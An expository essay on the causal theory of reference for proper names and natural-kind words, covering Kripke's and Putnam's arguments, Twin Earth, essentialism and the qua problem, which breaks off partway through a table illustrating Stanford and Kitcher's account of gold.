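# The causal theory of reference and its difficulties with natural-kind words

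## Why descriptions seemed not to fix what words stand for

The causal theory of reference is a philosophical theory of how words come to refer to, or stand for, things, as "Aristotle" stands for a certain Greek philosopher and "gold" for a certain metal. On this theory, a speaker's word stands for something because of the word's history. Somebody once tied the word to a thing, other people picked the word up, and today's speaker got it from them. The speaker's beliefs about the thing matter much less than philosophers had long assumed.

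Two American philosophers, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, arrived at the theory independently in the 1960s and 1970s. Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, the text of lectures from January 1970, began with the names of people and places and then extended his conclusions to words for natural kinds. A natural kind is a grouping that exists in nature independently of our classifying: gold, for instance, or on many views tigers. Words like "gold" and "tiger" are general, in that they are true of many things, and philosophers call everything a general word is true of its extension. The extension of "tiger" is all tigers. (Treating an extension as a set with sharp edges is a severe idealisation, as Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, admitted. Plenty of things are borderline cases of "tree".)

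### What a theory of reference has to explain

*Kripke's attack on descriptivism*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, raises the puzzle with "Hesperus", an old name for Venus as seen in the evening. Nobody has travelled to Venus to label it, yet people who have never seen the planet and know almost nothing about it can learn the name and use it to talk about that planet. A theory of reference should explain what connects the sound to the planet.

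The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) distinguishes a semantic theory, which assigns contents to the expressions of a language, from a foundational theory, which states the facts that give the expressions those contents. "'Gold' is true of all gold and of nothing else" belongs to a semantic theory. It is correct, but it doesn't explain how the word came to stand for that metal and not for brass. The causal theory is a foundational theory. Philosophers have often confused the two kinds, and Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference*, doubts whether the parties to the long debate over descriptions agree on what they are debating.

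### The description theory

In the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill held that a proper name has no descriptive meaning and simply stands for its bearer. The town of Dartmouth may owe its name to its position at the mouth of the river Dart, but if the river changed course we could still call the town Dartmouth without contradicting ourselves. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell rejected Mill's view and held that an ordinary name abbreviates a description. "Napoleon" might be short for "the emperor of the French who lost at Waterloo", and it refers to whoever fits that description.

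Kripke thought there was a very powerful case for the view that descriptions fix what names stand for. Nobody alive can point at Napoleon, so a speaker who is asked whom she means will offer facts about him, and it is natural to conclude that those facts connect her word to the man. The view also accounts for two things for which Mill had no comparable explanation. The first is how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" could be news. These are old names for Venus as people see it in the evening and in the morning, so on this view the sentence means that the thing we see in the evening is the thing we see in the morning, which astronomers had to find out. The second is the question whether Aristotle ever existed, which becomes the question whether anyone did the things we associate with his name.

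One weakness was obvious from the start. Different speakers associate different facts with "Aristotle", and a single speaker may be unsure which of them to treat as the definition. If the name just meant "the teacher of Alexander the Great", it would be a triviality that Aristotle taught Alexander, and it plainly isn't. John Searle, taking up a suggestion of Ludwig Wittgenstein's, proposed in 1958 that a whole cluster of descriptions stands behind each name, and that the bearer need only satisfy enough of them. Kripke restated this cluster theory as a series of claims about a speaker and a name "X":

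1. The speaker believes that X has certain properties, and these form the cluster.
2. She believes that one of the properties, or several together, single out exactly one individual.
3. If exactly one thing has most of the properties, perhaps after giving some of them more weight, then "X" refers to that thing.
4. If no single thing does, "X" refers to nothing.
5. She knows a priori, that is, without needing any evidence from experience, that if X exists then X has most of the properties.
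6. It is a necessary truth that if X exists then X has most of the properties.

Descriptivists need the last claim if they hold that the cluster gives the meaning of the name, but not if they hold only that it determines what the name refers to. Scott Soames, a philosopher of language, calls these positions strong and weak descriptivism, and stresses in *Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference* that Kripke needed different arguments against each.

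### The modal argument

Kripke argued against the strong version by considering what might have happened. Aristotle might have died young or never gone into teaching. When we describe such a situation, we are still talking about Aristotle and saying that he did none of the things he is famous for. But the description "the teacher of Alexander" could have applied to someone else, because another man might have taught Alexander. Similarly, nobody other than Richard Nixon could have been Nixon, although someone else, such as Hubert Humphrey, might have been the President of the United States in 1970.

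Kripke called an expression like "Nixon" a rigid designator, meaning that it picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which it picks out anything. He argued that names are rigid and the descriptions speakers usually offer are not, so a name cannot mean the same as one of those descriptions. Replacing the single description with a cluster of descriptions doesn't help. Searle had said that Aristotle necessarily had at least some of the properties commonly attributed to him, but that looks false, since Aristotle might have had none of the achievements he is known for.

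A descriptivist can try to repair this by making the description rigid. "Aristotle" would then mean "the person who *actually* taught Alexander", where "actually" ties the description to our history even when we discuss how history might have gone. This handles the examples about Nixon and Aristotle, but Soames objects that it fails for reports of belief. If history had run differently, Bill could have believed that Aristotle was fond of dogs without having any thought about our history. But if "Aristotle" means "the person who actually taught Alexander", then when we report Bill's belief we credit him with a thought he need not have, about who taught Alexander in our history.

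Even if the modal argument succeeds, it doesn't refute the weak version. In Kripke's example, someone stipulates that one metre is to be the length of a certain stick at a certain moment. The stick might have been hotter at that moment, and then it would not have been one metre long, so "one metre" doesn't mean "the length of that stick". The stipulation uses the stick to fix which length the phrase refers to, and the phrase then refers to that length in every situation we discuss. Descriptions may fix what names refer to in the same way. Kripke's other arguments are about whether they do, which is the question that matters for the causal theory.

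### Ignorance and error

Many people who have heard of Richard Feynman can say only that he was a physicist or something of the sort. They know that this description fits thousands of people, and they may be unable to tell Feynman from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann. Kripke judges that they still refer to Feynman when they use his name. If he is right, claim 2 is false, and speakers can refer to someone without even believing that they have a description that singles out one person. Better-informed speakers sometimes have only a circular description. They say that Einstein discovered the theory of relativity, but they can identify that theory only as Einstein's.

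In the argument from error, the speaker has a description that fits exactly one person, but the wrong one. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. Schmidt is then the only person who fits the description, so by claim 3, everyone who says "Gödel" has been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thinks it clear that they have instead been talking about Gödel and have a false belief about him.

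Judgements about a made-up fraud are a weak basis for a theory, and philosophers have since tested stories like this one on ordinary speakers. But Kripke also had real cases. Many people know of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms for the natural numbers. Richard Dedekind discovered them first, as Peano acknowledged in his footnotes. It would be very odd to tell those people that they had been talking about Dedekind all along. Biblical scholars hold that the prophet Jonah existed but regard nearly everything in the story about him as legend, so a name may still refer to its bearer even when the associated description fits nobody.

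A more careful description would be "the man to whom people commonly attribute the incompleteness proof", but Kripke replies that attributing the proof to Gödel already involves referring to Gödel. If each of us means by "Gödel" only the man to whom the rest attribute the proof, the attributions are circular and nobody has said who that man is. The most serious attempt at a better description is causal descriptivism, which includes in the description how the speaker came by the name.

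The same name can also seem to refer to different people in different remarks. If Schmidt wrote the proof, a student working through it who says "Gödel uses a diagonal argument in this step" may sound as if she is saying something true about Schmidt. Kripke explains this by distinguishing the person a speaker has in mind from the person the name refers to. Soames accepts that context can shift a particular use of "Gödel" towards Schmidt, but denies that this undermines the basic picture. That seems fair, but it means that answers to the question "whom is she referring to?" count for little unless the context is specified.

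Descriptions can still fix reference when someone first gives a name. The London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders, and Kripke thinks the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier may have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, by describing it as the planet disturbing the orbits of certain others. But most of us learn most names long after they were first given.

### From names to kind words

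Immanuel Kant used "gold is a yellow metal" as his example of a truth that one can know just by analysing one's concept of gold. Kripke asks us to suppose that gold is really blue, and that odd atmospheric conditions around the mines have fooled everybody into thinking it yellow. He thinks the newspapers would then announce that gold has turned out to be blue, not that there is no gold. Similarly, if an optical illusion had led explorers to credit tigers with four legs when they have three, we would conclude that tigers have three legs. Putnam argued in an early paper that if the creatures we call cats turned out to be robots (or demons, in Kripke's variation), we would say that cats were not animals after all.

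Fitting the description isn't enough, either. Iron pyrites, or fool's gold, shares many of the marks by which people first recognised gold, but it is a different substance. An animal that looked exactly like a tiger but turned out to be a reptile would not be a tiger.

Kripke rejects the obvious objection that science has changed the meaning of these words by replacing a concept based on appearance with one based on structure. He thinks that people who knew nothing about the insides of tigers already used "tiger" for a species, and were prepared to exclude a lookalike whose insides turned out to be completely different. Much of the causal theory of kind words depends on whether he is right about those earlier speakers.

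People can also refer to a natural kind without knowing what distinguishes it from others. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. Yet when he used the word "elm" he referred to elms, and when he used "beech" he referred to beeches.

### Twin Earth

Putnam's best-known argument generalizes this point. In *Meaning and reference*, Putnam (1973) identified two assumptions in the traditional theory of meaning, that knowing the meaning of a word is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state and that the meaning of a word determines its extension. He argued that nothing could satisfy both. By a psychological state he meant a *narrow* one, which doesn't presuppose the existence of anything besides the person in it. Being jealous of someone, in the ordinary sense, is not narrow, because it requires the other person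 to exist.

Twin Earth is an imaginary planet almost exactly like ours. The one important difference is that the liquid that fills its lakes and seas, falls as rain and quenches thirst has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ, instead of H2O. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell the two liquids apart without chemistry. Some of the planet's people speak what sounds like English, and they call XYZ "water". Visitors from Earth would at first assume that the word had its usual meaning, and would correct themselves once they had analysed the liquid. The word "water" is true of H2O but not XYZ when Earth's speakers use it, and of XYZ but not H2O when Twin Earth's speakers do.

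The story can be set in 1750, before chemists on either planet could have detected the difference. Oscar1 lives on Earth and Oscar2 on Twin Earth, and they have the same beliefs about the stuff each calls "water". They may even match in every feeling and silent thought. Exact physical duplication would be a problem, because a human body is mostly H2O, but Putnam says his stories do not depend on it. He holds that Oscar1's word was already true of H2O in 1750, and Oscar2's of XYZ.

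Twin Earth is meant to show that two speakers can be in the same narrow psychological state while the same word has a different extension for each of them. It follows that this state does not by itself determine what a speaker's words are true of. The further conclusion, that meanings "just ain't in the head", also requires the premise that meaning determines extension. A handout from the University of Vermont separates the two steps: if meaning determines extension, and psychological state does not, then psychological state does not determine meaning. Putnam accepts the premise, but someone who would rather keep meanings in the head can reject it and say that the Oscars mean the same by "water" although their words are true of different things.

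The story also relies on the judgement that "water" had the same extension in 1750 as it has now. Putnam defends this judgement by arguing that speakers have always used the word for whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around them, and that it may take centuries of research to find out which samples are the same liquid.

Twin Earth is the standard argument for externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. It is a weaker argument against descriptions than people sometimes suppose, because both Oscars could be using the description "the liquid in the lakes around here", which fits H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. The cases of ignorance and error are needed to show that such a description isn't all that fixes what the word refers to.

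### Grounding and borrowing

The causal theory replaces the speaker's description with a history in two parts. The first part is grounding, in which contact with a thing or a sample ties a word to it. Philosophers often call a word's first grounding a baptism. For example, parents name a baby, or someone points at a star and names it. People ground a kind word by applying it to some samples, and the word then covers everything of the same kind, by a rule that needs spelling out.

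The other part is borrowing, in which a speaker acquires a word from others and uses it to refer to what they referred to. The baby's parents talk about her to friends, the friends talk to others, and eventually the name reaches people who can refer to her even though they have never met her and could not pick her out. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) explains, borrowers need not remember who lent them the name. They need only be historically connected to people who already had it. In the same way, someone who has hardly ever seen gold can still talk about it. This is externalism again, since the speaker may know nothing about the events that give the word its reference.

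Kripke insisted that he was offering "a better picture" and not a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. He recognized that a causal chain isn't enough. One may well run from our use of "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name are probably not talking about him. If someone hears about Napoleon and gives his name to her pet aardvark, her new use is causally linked to the emperor but refers to the aardvark. Kripke therefore required that the person who receives a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person she got it from. As he pointed out, this requirement takes the notion of reference for granted, so the picture doesn't explain reference in other terms.

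Kripke wasn't certain that the extra condition was enough, either. If a teacher tells her class that one George Smith squared the circle, using the first name that comes into her head, and it happens to be her neighbour's, he was unsure whether the pupils would then have a false belief about the neighbour. He also said that he would make even less effort to state an exact theory for kind words than he had for names.

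## How samples fix the extension of a kind word

Kripke declined to state an exact theory for kind words, but he described how one might be introduced. In his example, someone standing over a pile of yellow nuggets declares that gold is the substance that all of them, or almost all, consist of. She is in contact with samples, and she intends to name the kind of stuff they are, not just the pile. Her word is then true of everything of the same kind, including gold still underground and gold on planets nobody will ever visit.

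We can write this out as a rule for any kind word T:

*x is in the extension of T if and only if x bears the same-kind relation to most of the actual samples of T, whatever possible situation x is in.*

The same-kind relation is the one a thing must bear to the samples for the word to be true of it. For "gold" it is presumably being the same substance, and for "tiger" being the same species. The rule doesn't include colour, stripes or any other feature by which people recognize the samples. Speakers use these features to classify new things, but they may later find that a feature was peculiar to the first samples. For example, all the gold people first came across might have been yellow, although some gold is white.

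A few samples can stand in for a whole kind only if the kind has some unity. Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, described natural kinds as classes whose usual distinguishing features are "held together", or even explained, by deep-lying mechanisms. Philosophers often use "underlying nature" for the hidden constitution or history that holds a kind's features together. Kripke points out that animals that live together, look alike and mate with each other usually form a single kind, so people had good reason to expect such unity in tigers, though they could have been wrong.

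The words "almost all" in the declaration allow for some fool's gold in the pile. If a few nuggets turn out to be pyrites, we say they were never gold. If the pile is much more mixed, Kripke thinks reactions will vary, and speakers may recognize two kinds of gold or drop the word.

Kripke also describes a case that is a problem for the rule even though the samples are perfectly uniform. Some people discover a set of objects and, because of a mistaken observation, believe that the objects have a characteristic that rules out their belonging to a familiar kind, L. They introduce the name "K" for the supposed new kind, but later learn that all the objects are ordinary members of L. By the rule, "K" should be a second word for L, but Kripke thinks we would surely say that there is no such kind as K. If nobody had previously identified L, he thinks we might well have said that K exists and that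 its discoverers were wrong about the characteristic. He regards such cases as untypical, but they suggest that whether a grounding succeeds can depend on which kinds people have already named, as well as on the samples and the intention to name their kind.

### Whether anyone performs a baptism

People sometimes introduce a kind word on a particular occasion, as when chemists isolate a new element and announce a name for it. But nobody supposes that "gold" or "tiger" began this way, and Kripke calls his baptism of gold hypothetical and somewhat artificial. In a footnote he admits that it may be hard to say which items made up the original sample, since different people may have discovered gold independently at different times. He doubts that this changes the picture much.

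Putnam's account of pointing helps explain why an old kind word might not need a first baptism. When Putnam points at a glass and says "this liquid is called water", he presupposes that the liquid is the same as most of the stuff that he and other speakers have called "water" on other occasions. If somebody has filled the glass with gin, he doesn't want his explanation to stand. So the liquid in the glass matters only as a representative of the stuff speakers have already called "water". For an old word, we can take all of that stuff as the sample, so no first occasion is needed. "Baptism" is then a metaphor for the way a use became settled. Speakers regularly applied the word to certain stuff, and they were prepared to withdraw it from any piece that turned out to differ in its nature from the rest.

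Whether past speakers were prepared to do this is a factual question. Putnam considers Archimedes and a piece of metal, X, that we can distinguish from gold but no Greek of the time could have. He claims that the Greek word for gold was never true of X. If we could go back and do experiments in front of Archimedes, X might separate into two metals when melted, or vaporize at a different temperature from his other samples. He could see without modern chemistry that X behaved unlike the rest of what he called gold, and Putnam expects that he would eventually have concluded that it might not be gold.

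But Archimedes might have answered that X's colour and weight were enough to make it gold. In that case his word would have followed a different rule from ours. Putnam concedes that we can't be certain how ancient Greek kind words worked, and claims certainty only about present-day English. This concedes more than he suggests, because he also says that "gold" and its Greek counterpart have had essentially the same extension for two thousand years.

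### Other possible situations

Putnam writes the same-kind relation between liquids as "same-L", short for "is the same liquid as". He calls it a theoretical relation because it takes research to establish whether two samples stand in it, and later research can always overturn the answer.

The rule ends with a clause about possible situations, and there are two ways to understand how a sample fixes reference across them:

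- In every possible situation W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff the speaker points to in W.
- In every possible situation W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff the speaker points to in the actual world.

If the speaker's glass and all the lakes had contained XYZ, the liquid from Putnam's Twin Earth story, then on the first reading water would have been XYZ. On the second, there would have been no water, only something that people there call "water". Putnam holds that we intend the second reading when we explain the word by pointing, which makes "water" a rigid designator.

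The second reading requires us to compare samples across possible situations. Such comparisons are familiar. For example, somebody who would have been five feet tall if she had eaten better would have been the same height as a person who is five feet tall now. But the philosopher Nathan Salmon points out in *How Things Have to Be* that Putnam's formula needs a small correction. It should refer to the liquid that the sample actually is, regardless of what the sample would have been in the other situation. This fits Kripke's remark that gold might have existed even if the particular items in the original sample had not.

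Putnam also makes this point by saying that "water" has an unnoticed indexical component. An indexical is a word, such as "I" or "here", whose reference depends on who uses it and where. He suggests that "water" stands for stuff suitably similar to the water *around here*. He thinks Kripke's claim that kind words are rigid makes the same point.

The comparison with indexicals fits how the word got its reference but would mislead about its later uses. "Here" changes its reference whenever the speaker moves, but "water" does not. If a traveller from Earth lands beside a lake of XYZ and says "that's water", she is mistaken, even though XYZ is now the liquid around her.

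### Interests

Putnam says that two things are the same liquid if both are liquids and they agree in their *important* physical properties. Which properties are important depends on our interests, so nature alone does not determine what counts as the same liquid. Normally the important properties are structural, meaning what a thing is ultimately made of and how its ingredients combine to produce its visible features. But a chemist may use "water" only for the pure compound, while other people use it for the stuff in Lake Michigan. Someone who drinks XYZ and washes in it may sometimes call it water. Putnam also thinks that if explorers found animals on Mars that looked just like tigers but had a chemistry based on silicon instead of carbon, whether they were tigers would depend on the context.

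*Externalism without Essentialism* describes a stricter position called metaphysical realism about natural kinds. On that view, kinds are independent of our minds and interests, and two kinds can share members only if one falls wholly inside the other, as tigers fall inside mammals. Putnam's remark about importance is hard to reconcile with the claim that kinds are independent of our interests. It is easier to reconcile with externalism, because our interests may determine which relation a use of "water" involves, and facts about the liquids may then determine which of them stand in that relation to the samples, whatever we believe about them.

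On this account, though, a speaker can't give her word an extension just by having some samples and a general wish to name their kind. Something must also determine which same-kind relation she means.

### What a speaker still has to know

Descriptions still have a role in Putnam's theory. If someone points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger, Putnam allows that the speaker's word "tiger" might still have the usual extension, but says that the speaker hasn't properly acquired it. English speakers expect one another to know that tigers are large striped cats. Putnam calls such a standard idea of a kind a stereotype. The stereotype of an elm is much less detailed. It is roughly that of an ordinary deciduous tree, so it fits beeches just as well.

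What speakers have to know to understand a kind word depends on their community. Putnam imagines a tribe in which nobody counts as knowing the words for elms and beeches unless they can tell the trees apart. He thinks that translating the tribe's word for elms as "elm" would be only approximately right, although the two words are true of exactly the same trees.

A stereotype need not be accurate. An albino tiger is still a tiger, and the stereotype might even rest on unrepresentative samples. (Putnam also gives the example that chemically pure gold is nearly white, but it is actually yellow.) Stereotypes are useful because most of them are roughly right about typical members of the kind, and people could hardly communicate if they were not.

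Putnam builds this into a four-part form for describing a word's meaning. The entry for "water" would list its grammatical category (a mass noun), the broad category of thing it stands for (a natural kind, a liquid), the stereotype (colourless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching) and the extension (H2O, give or take impurities). The first three parts describe what a competent speaker has to know, but the fourth does not, since someone can use the word well without having heard of hydrogen. Because the form includes the extension, words with different extensions differ in meaning by definition. The form also separates two questions that the description theory had treated as one, namely what a speaker must have in her head and what her word is true of. Putnam thinks the answer to the second often depends on other speakers, since few of us can test for gold.

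### Cats, robots and demons

The linguist Jerrold Katz objected to Putnam's story about cats that turn out to be robots. Katz said that if everything we had called a cat were a robot controlled from Mars, we should conclude that there are no cats. We might say "cats have turned out to be robots", but this would be a deviant way of saying that the things we had been *calling* cats are robots.

Putnam replies that such a paraphrase could explain away anything anyone says. He also thinks Katz has usage backwards, since it would be natural to say "There are no cats" if we had all been hallucinating, but very odd to say it if cats turned out to be robots. This seems right about cats, but it doesn't hold for every noun. Putnam admits that if pencils turned out to be living organisms, people might say either that pencils are organisms or that there are no pencils.

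In Kripke's version, the creatures turn out to be demons. He describes the original concept of a cat as the concept of *that kind of thing*, where we identify the kind by typical instances. For all anyone knew at first, those instances might have been demons, so nobody could know a priori that cats are animals. But given that cats are animals, Kripke holds that if cat-shaped demons had prowled the streets in their place, they would have been demons masquerading as cats, and not cats that were demons.

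If the story describes what the actual samples are, then cats are demons, but if the actual samples are animals and the story only describes how things might have gone, then the demons are not cats. Both conclusions follow from the rule if being the same kind as an animal requires being an animal, because the rule always defines the kind by the actual samples.

### Why gold must have atomic number 79

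Kripke and Putnam concluded that some necessary truths can be known only through experience. Earlier philosophers had generally assumed that whatever is necessary can be known a priori. For gold, which has atomic number 79 (the number of protons in each of its atoms), the argument runs as follows, leaving impurities aside:

1. In any possible situation, a thing is gold if and only if it is a sample of the substance that most of our actual samples belong to.
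2. Those actual samples consist of the element with atomic number 79.
3. If the samples of a substance actually consist of a certain element, then in every possible situation all samples of that substance consist of that element.
4. Therefore, in every possible situation, anything that is gold consists of the element with atomic number 79.

Anything that is gold in some other possible situation belongs, by premise 1, to the same substance as our samples. By premise 2, our samples consist of element 79, and by premise 3, so does everything else that belongs to their substance in any situation. Premise 1 is the rule for "gold", and someone who fixes the word's reference this way can know it a priori. Premise 2 is a discovery of physics and chemistry, so we could learn the conclusion only from experience.

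There could have been a compound with all the properties by which people originally recognized gold. Someone who found it would have had the same evidence as the first people to find gold, but it would not have been gold. Kripke says that people are describing this possibility loosely when they say that gold could have turned out to be a compound. An opponent may object that if gold could have turned out to be a compound, it could have been one. Kripke accepts that inference but denies that its premise is strictly true.

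### Salmon's objection

The third premise is about what makes two samples the same substance. It is a form of essentialism, the view that things or kinds have some properties they could not have lacked, beyond trivial ones such as not being both red and not red. The premise is not part of chemistry or the theory of reference.

Salmon, who builds on an analysis by Keith Donnellan, reconstructs Putnam's argument about water in much the same form and shows why it needs the third premise. We have learned from experience that water is H2O, but also that it is the liquid that covers most of the Earth's surface. The rule for "water" and the word's rigidity are the same in both cases. Yet nobody would infer that water necessarily covers most of the Earth, since methane might have done so instead. The two arguments differ only because we already believe that a substance could have been in a different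 place but could not have had a different composition. That belief is about substances, and no account of how "water" came to refer to one of them will justify it.

Putnam gets the premise by saying that we can understand "the same liquid", across possible situations, as sharing important physical properties. He is free to do so, but then he has assumed essentialism rather than derived it. Kripke is more guarded. He says that anything without the properties in question would not be gold "provided these properties form the basis of what the substance is", a condition that plays the same role in his argument as premise 3.

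A philosopher might think that gold could have had a different inner structure if the laws of physics had been different. She could still agree with Kripke about how the word "gold" got its reference, that the word is rigid, and what atomic number every nugget on Earth has. They would disagree only about what gold could have been like, and facts about language don't settle that question.

Salmon (1979), in *How Not to Derive Essentialism from the Theory of Reference*, finds a similar gap in one of Kripke's arguments about individual objects. Kripke wanted to show that a table made from one block of wood could not have come from an entirely different block. Call the table B, and suppose that somebody had made B from its own block and a second table, D, from the other. B and D would then have been two tables, and things that are distinct in one possible situation are distinct in all of them.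 So D could not have been B, even if D had been the only table anyone made. But to show that no table made from the second block could have been B, Kripke also needs to assume that D is the only table that could have come from that block, which is again an assumption about the essences of tables.

Salmon finds the arguments for the new theory of reference overwhelmingly persuasive and Kripke's essentialism quite plausible. He denies only that essentialism follows from the theory. Kripke replied, in the preface he later added to his lectures, that he had never aimed to prove essentialism from the theory of reference alone.

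The theory does not need the third premise to account for the actual extension of "gold". To tell whether a ring is gold, a jeweller needs to know whether it is the same substance as the samples, but not what that substance might have been like under different laws of physics.

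## Why one sample belongs to many kinds, and the reply that adds a description

An echidna is a spiny animal from Australia and New Guinea. Someone who points at one and says "let's call that kind of thing an echidna" is also pointing at a monotreme (the order of egg-laying mammals, which includes the platypus), a mammal and a vertebrate. Her word is supposed to apply to everything of the same kind as her sample. If "same kind" means belonging to the same order, the word applies to platypuses too. It would even apply to trout if having a backbone were enough. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny use this example in their textbook *Language and Reality* to ask why the word covers only echidnas.

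Sterelny raised the difficulty in a 1983 paper, and Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, credits him with naming it the qua problem. "Qua" is Latin for "as", and the problem is to explain why a grounding ties a word to its sample as an echidna and not as a mammal.

### Three forms of the problem

One of the three forms of the qua problem is whether a new word stands for a thing or for one of its features. Someone pointing at a tiger could be naming its stripes, and someone pointing at a nugget could be naming its colour or shape.

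A related difficulty is determining how much of the thing the word stands for. In Devitt's example, the person who names a cat Nana may see only her head peering round a corner for a few seconds, yet "Nana" names the whole cat for her whole life. Similarly, Reinikainen (2024) points out in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms* that for a long time people could see only one side of the Moon, but nobody thinks they had named only that side.

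The echidna example raises a difficulty about kinds. The difficulty goes beyond choosing between levels of zoological classification, because a sample also belongs to kinds that no zoologist would recognize. A horse may be a pet, and a kangaroo is a source of food and a tourist attraction. All three forms of the problem arise at once for a natural-kind word, because people can point at a kind only by pointing at some of its members.

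Devitt and Sterelny accept that "tiger" refers to tigers. But they point out that people can name any of these other things too, and often have, since English contains the words "stripe", "mammal" and "pet". So something must be different when somebody names a species rather than a pattern of fur.

Collecting more samples can rule out kinds that are too narrow. Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, place the kind that "tiger" names between the genus *Panthera*, which also includes lions and leopards, and the Sumatran tiger. If the samples include a tiger from Siberia, the word can't be confined to Sumatran tigers. But every collection of tigers is also a collection of mammals, so no number of tigers will rule out the broader kinds. To exclude those, speakers need foils, things the word is meant not to cover, such as a lion.

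In another version of the problem, Iikawa and Sasaki say that if people identify gold by its glitter, nothing determines whether "gold" stands for gold or for another glittering metal such as platinum. This is a problem for someone who fixes reference by appearance alone. A nugget of gold is not also a sample of platinum, so contact with the nugget rules out platinum as the kind named. But contact doesn't rule out *metal*, because the nugget is also a sample of metal.

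### Why an intention to name the kind is not enough

The obvious reply is that the speaker meant echidnas, and Kripke's own account relies on her intention to name the kind her samples belong to. She may well have meant echidnas, but the same question arises about her intention. She thinks "that kind of animal", and her sample belongs to several kinds, so the reply still has to explain what makes her thought about echidnas rather than monotremes.

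Philosophers call the aboutness of thoughts and words *intentionality*. Devitt and Sterelny hoped the causal theory would help explain it naturalistically, in terms of causes and other relations that the sciences can study. But if the explanation has to start from a thought that is already about the right kind, it assumes a case of what it was meant to explain. Devitt and Sterelny accept this, and say that citing the speaker's intention to name the whole cat does not help unless one can also say what makes it an intention about the whole cat.

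How serious this problem is depends on what the theory is meant to do. Kripke offered a picture and openly took the notion of reference for granted, so an unexplained intention is only a small problem for him. But Devitt and Sterelny wanted to explain reference, and for them it leaves a gap in the account of how words first come to refer to things. Devitt later wondered whether he had been wrong to struggle with the problem, since it may belong more to psychology than to philosophy.

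Sterelny first answered, in the 1983 paper, that the namer must have in mind some of the sample's causal powers. Someone who thinks of a cat as a mouse-catcher is thinking of a power it has because of its nature as a cat. The namer must also be able to recognize members of the kind fairly reliably. Jutronić objects that a cat has causal powers as an animal as well as powers as a cat, and that Sterelny doesn't explain how the namer comes to have the right ones in mind.

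### The hybrid theory

In *Language and Reality*, Devitt and Sterelny explored a compromise with the description theory. They suggested that the namer must, at some level, think of whatever is causing her experience under a general category such as "animal" or "material object". Suppose she sees a tiger and thinks "this animal species". More than a million species fit that description, so it doesn't identify tigers by itself, but she is in contact with a member of only one of them. The description is still needed because she is equally in contact with a mammal and with some stripes, which it excludes.

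The basic hybrid theory holds that grounding needs both causal contact with the thing named and a description true of it. Reinikainen points out that the description must also be informative, meaning that it rules something out. "That thing" rules out nothing, and "that material thing" rules out so little that the speaker could still be naming the tiger's stripes.

Requiring the description to be true gives the hybrid theory an advantage over one that relies on contact alone. People who accused their neighbours of witchcraft were in contact with real women and applied the word "witch" to them. If contact were enough, "witch" ought to refer to whatever kind those women belonged to, and there would have been witches. But the accusers thought of the women as having magical powers. That description was false, so on the hybrid theory the grounding failed and the word is true of nobody.

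But the category has to be at the right level. There are four living species of echidna, one with a short beak and three with long beaks. If the person who introduced "echidna" had thought "this animal species" while looking at a short-beaked one, her word would not have been true of the other three. Devitt allows that people can ground the same word many times, so others may have later widened its use by applying it to long-beaked animals. But they could hardly have done so while thinking "the same species", and most people who name animals don't know whether they are naming a species, a genus or a family.

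Some categories fail to select a kind because kinds don't form a single hierarchy. Iikawa and Sasaki take this objection from the philosopher Crane, who uses the example of Newtonian fluids. The viscosity of these fluids stays the same however fast one stirs them. Physicists and chemists both use this category, and it cuts across the classification of liquids by composition. Water is both a Newtonian fluid and a chemical compound, so someone who points at a glass of water and thinks "this kind of liquid" hasn't settled whether she means the compound or Newtonian fluids in general.

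Putnam and Kripke may already have allowed for something like the hybrid theory. Geçmen (2014), in *Interest-Relative Determination of Reference for the So-Called Natural Kind Terms*, notes that Putnam used the category "liquid" in his account of "water", and that Kripke accepted necessary truths that place one kind under another, such as "cats are animals". The comparison works better for Putnam, because his explanation of "water", "*this liquid* is called water", includes the category. But Kripke held that nobody could know a priori that cats are animals, so he can't have thought that people introduced "cat" by stipulating that it names a kind of animal.

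According to *Putnam's theory of natural kinds and their names is not the same*, Putnam's account of sameness of substance prevents the qua problem from arising because it requires agreement in important physical properties. If composition is what matters in a given context, flowing like water isn't enough to make something water. This narrows the choice of kind, but it relies on a category word and on the speakers' interests, so it doesn't solve the problem through causal contact alone.

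### Stanford and Kitcher's definition

P. Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher published a more exact hybrid theory in 2000. Schloeder, in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, gives their definition in full. A community that introduces a natural-kind word has three things:

- a range of samples;
- a range of foils;
- a list of properties, φ1 to φn, that members of the community can use. Every sample has all of these properties, and every foil lacks at least one of them.

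The word then refers to whatever has a certain inner constitution, K, where K meets two conditions:

1. For every sample and every property on the list, K is part of the total cause of that sample's having that property.
2. None of the foils has K.

The properties on the list direct the word towards a constitution that nobody needs to have identified. They don't define the kind, because a thing that has K can belong without having all of them, and having all of them isn't enough to belong. John Locke had argued in the seventeenth century that people can't sort things by hidden natures they know nothing about. Stanford and Kitcher reply that people can conjecture that the properties they observe share an underlying cause, and can name the things that have this cause in common. If there is no such cause, the word refers to nothing, although people may go on using it for a while, assuming that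 it refers to something.

Their main example is gold. Let the samples be a nugget, a ring and a coin, and suppose for simplicity that the ring and the coin are unalloyed. Let the foils be a lump of iron pyrites and a piece of brass. The community's list might be that a thing is yellow, that one can beat it into thin sheets, that it is heavy for its size and that it doesn't tarnish. The foils then fail as they should, since pyrites shatters under a hammer and brass tarnishes. Three candidates for K compare as follows:

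| Candidate for K | Do all the samples have it? | Does either foil have it? | Does it help to cause every listed property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a metal | Yes | Yes, brass | Arguably |
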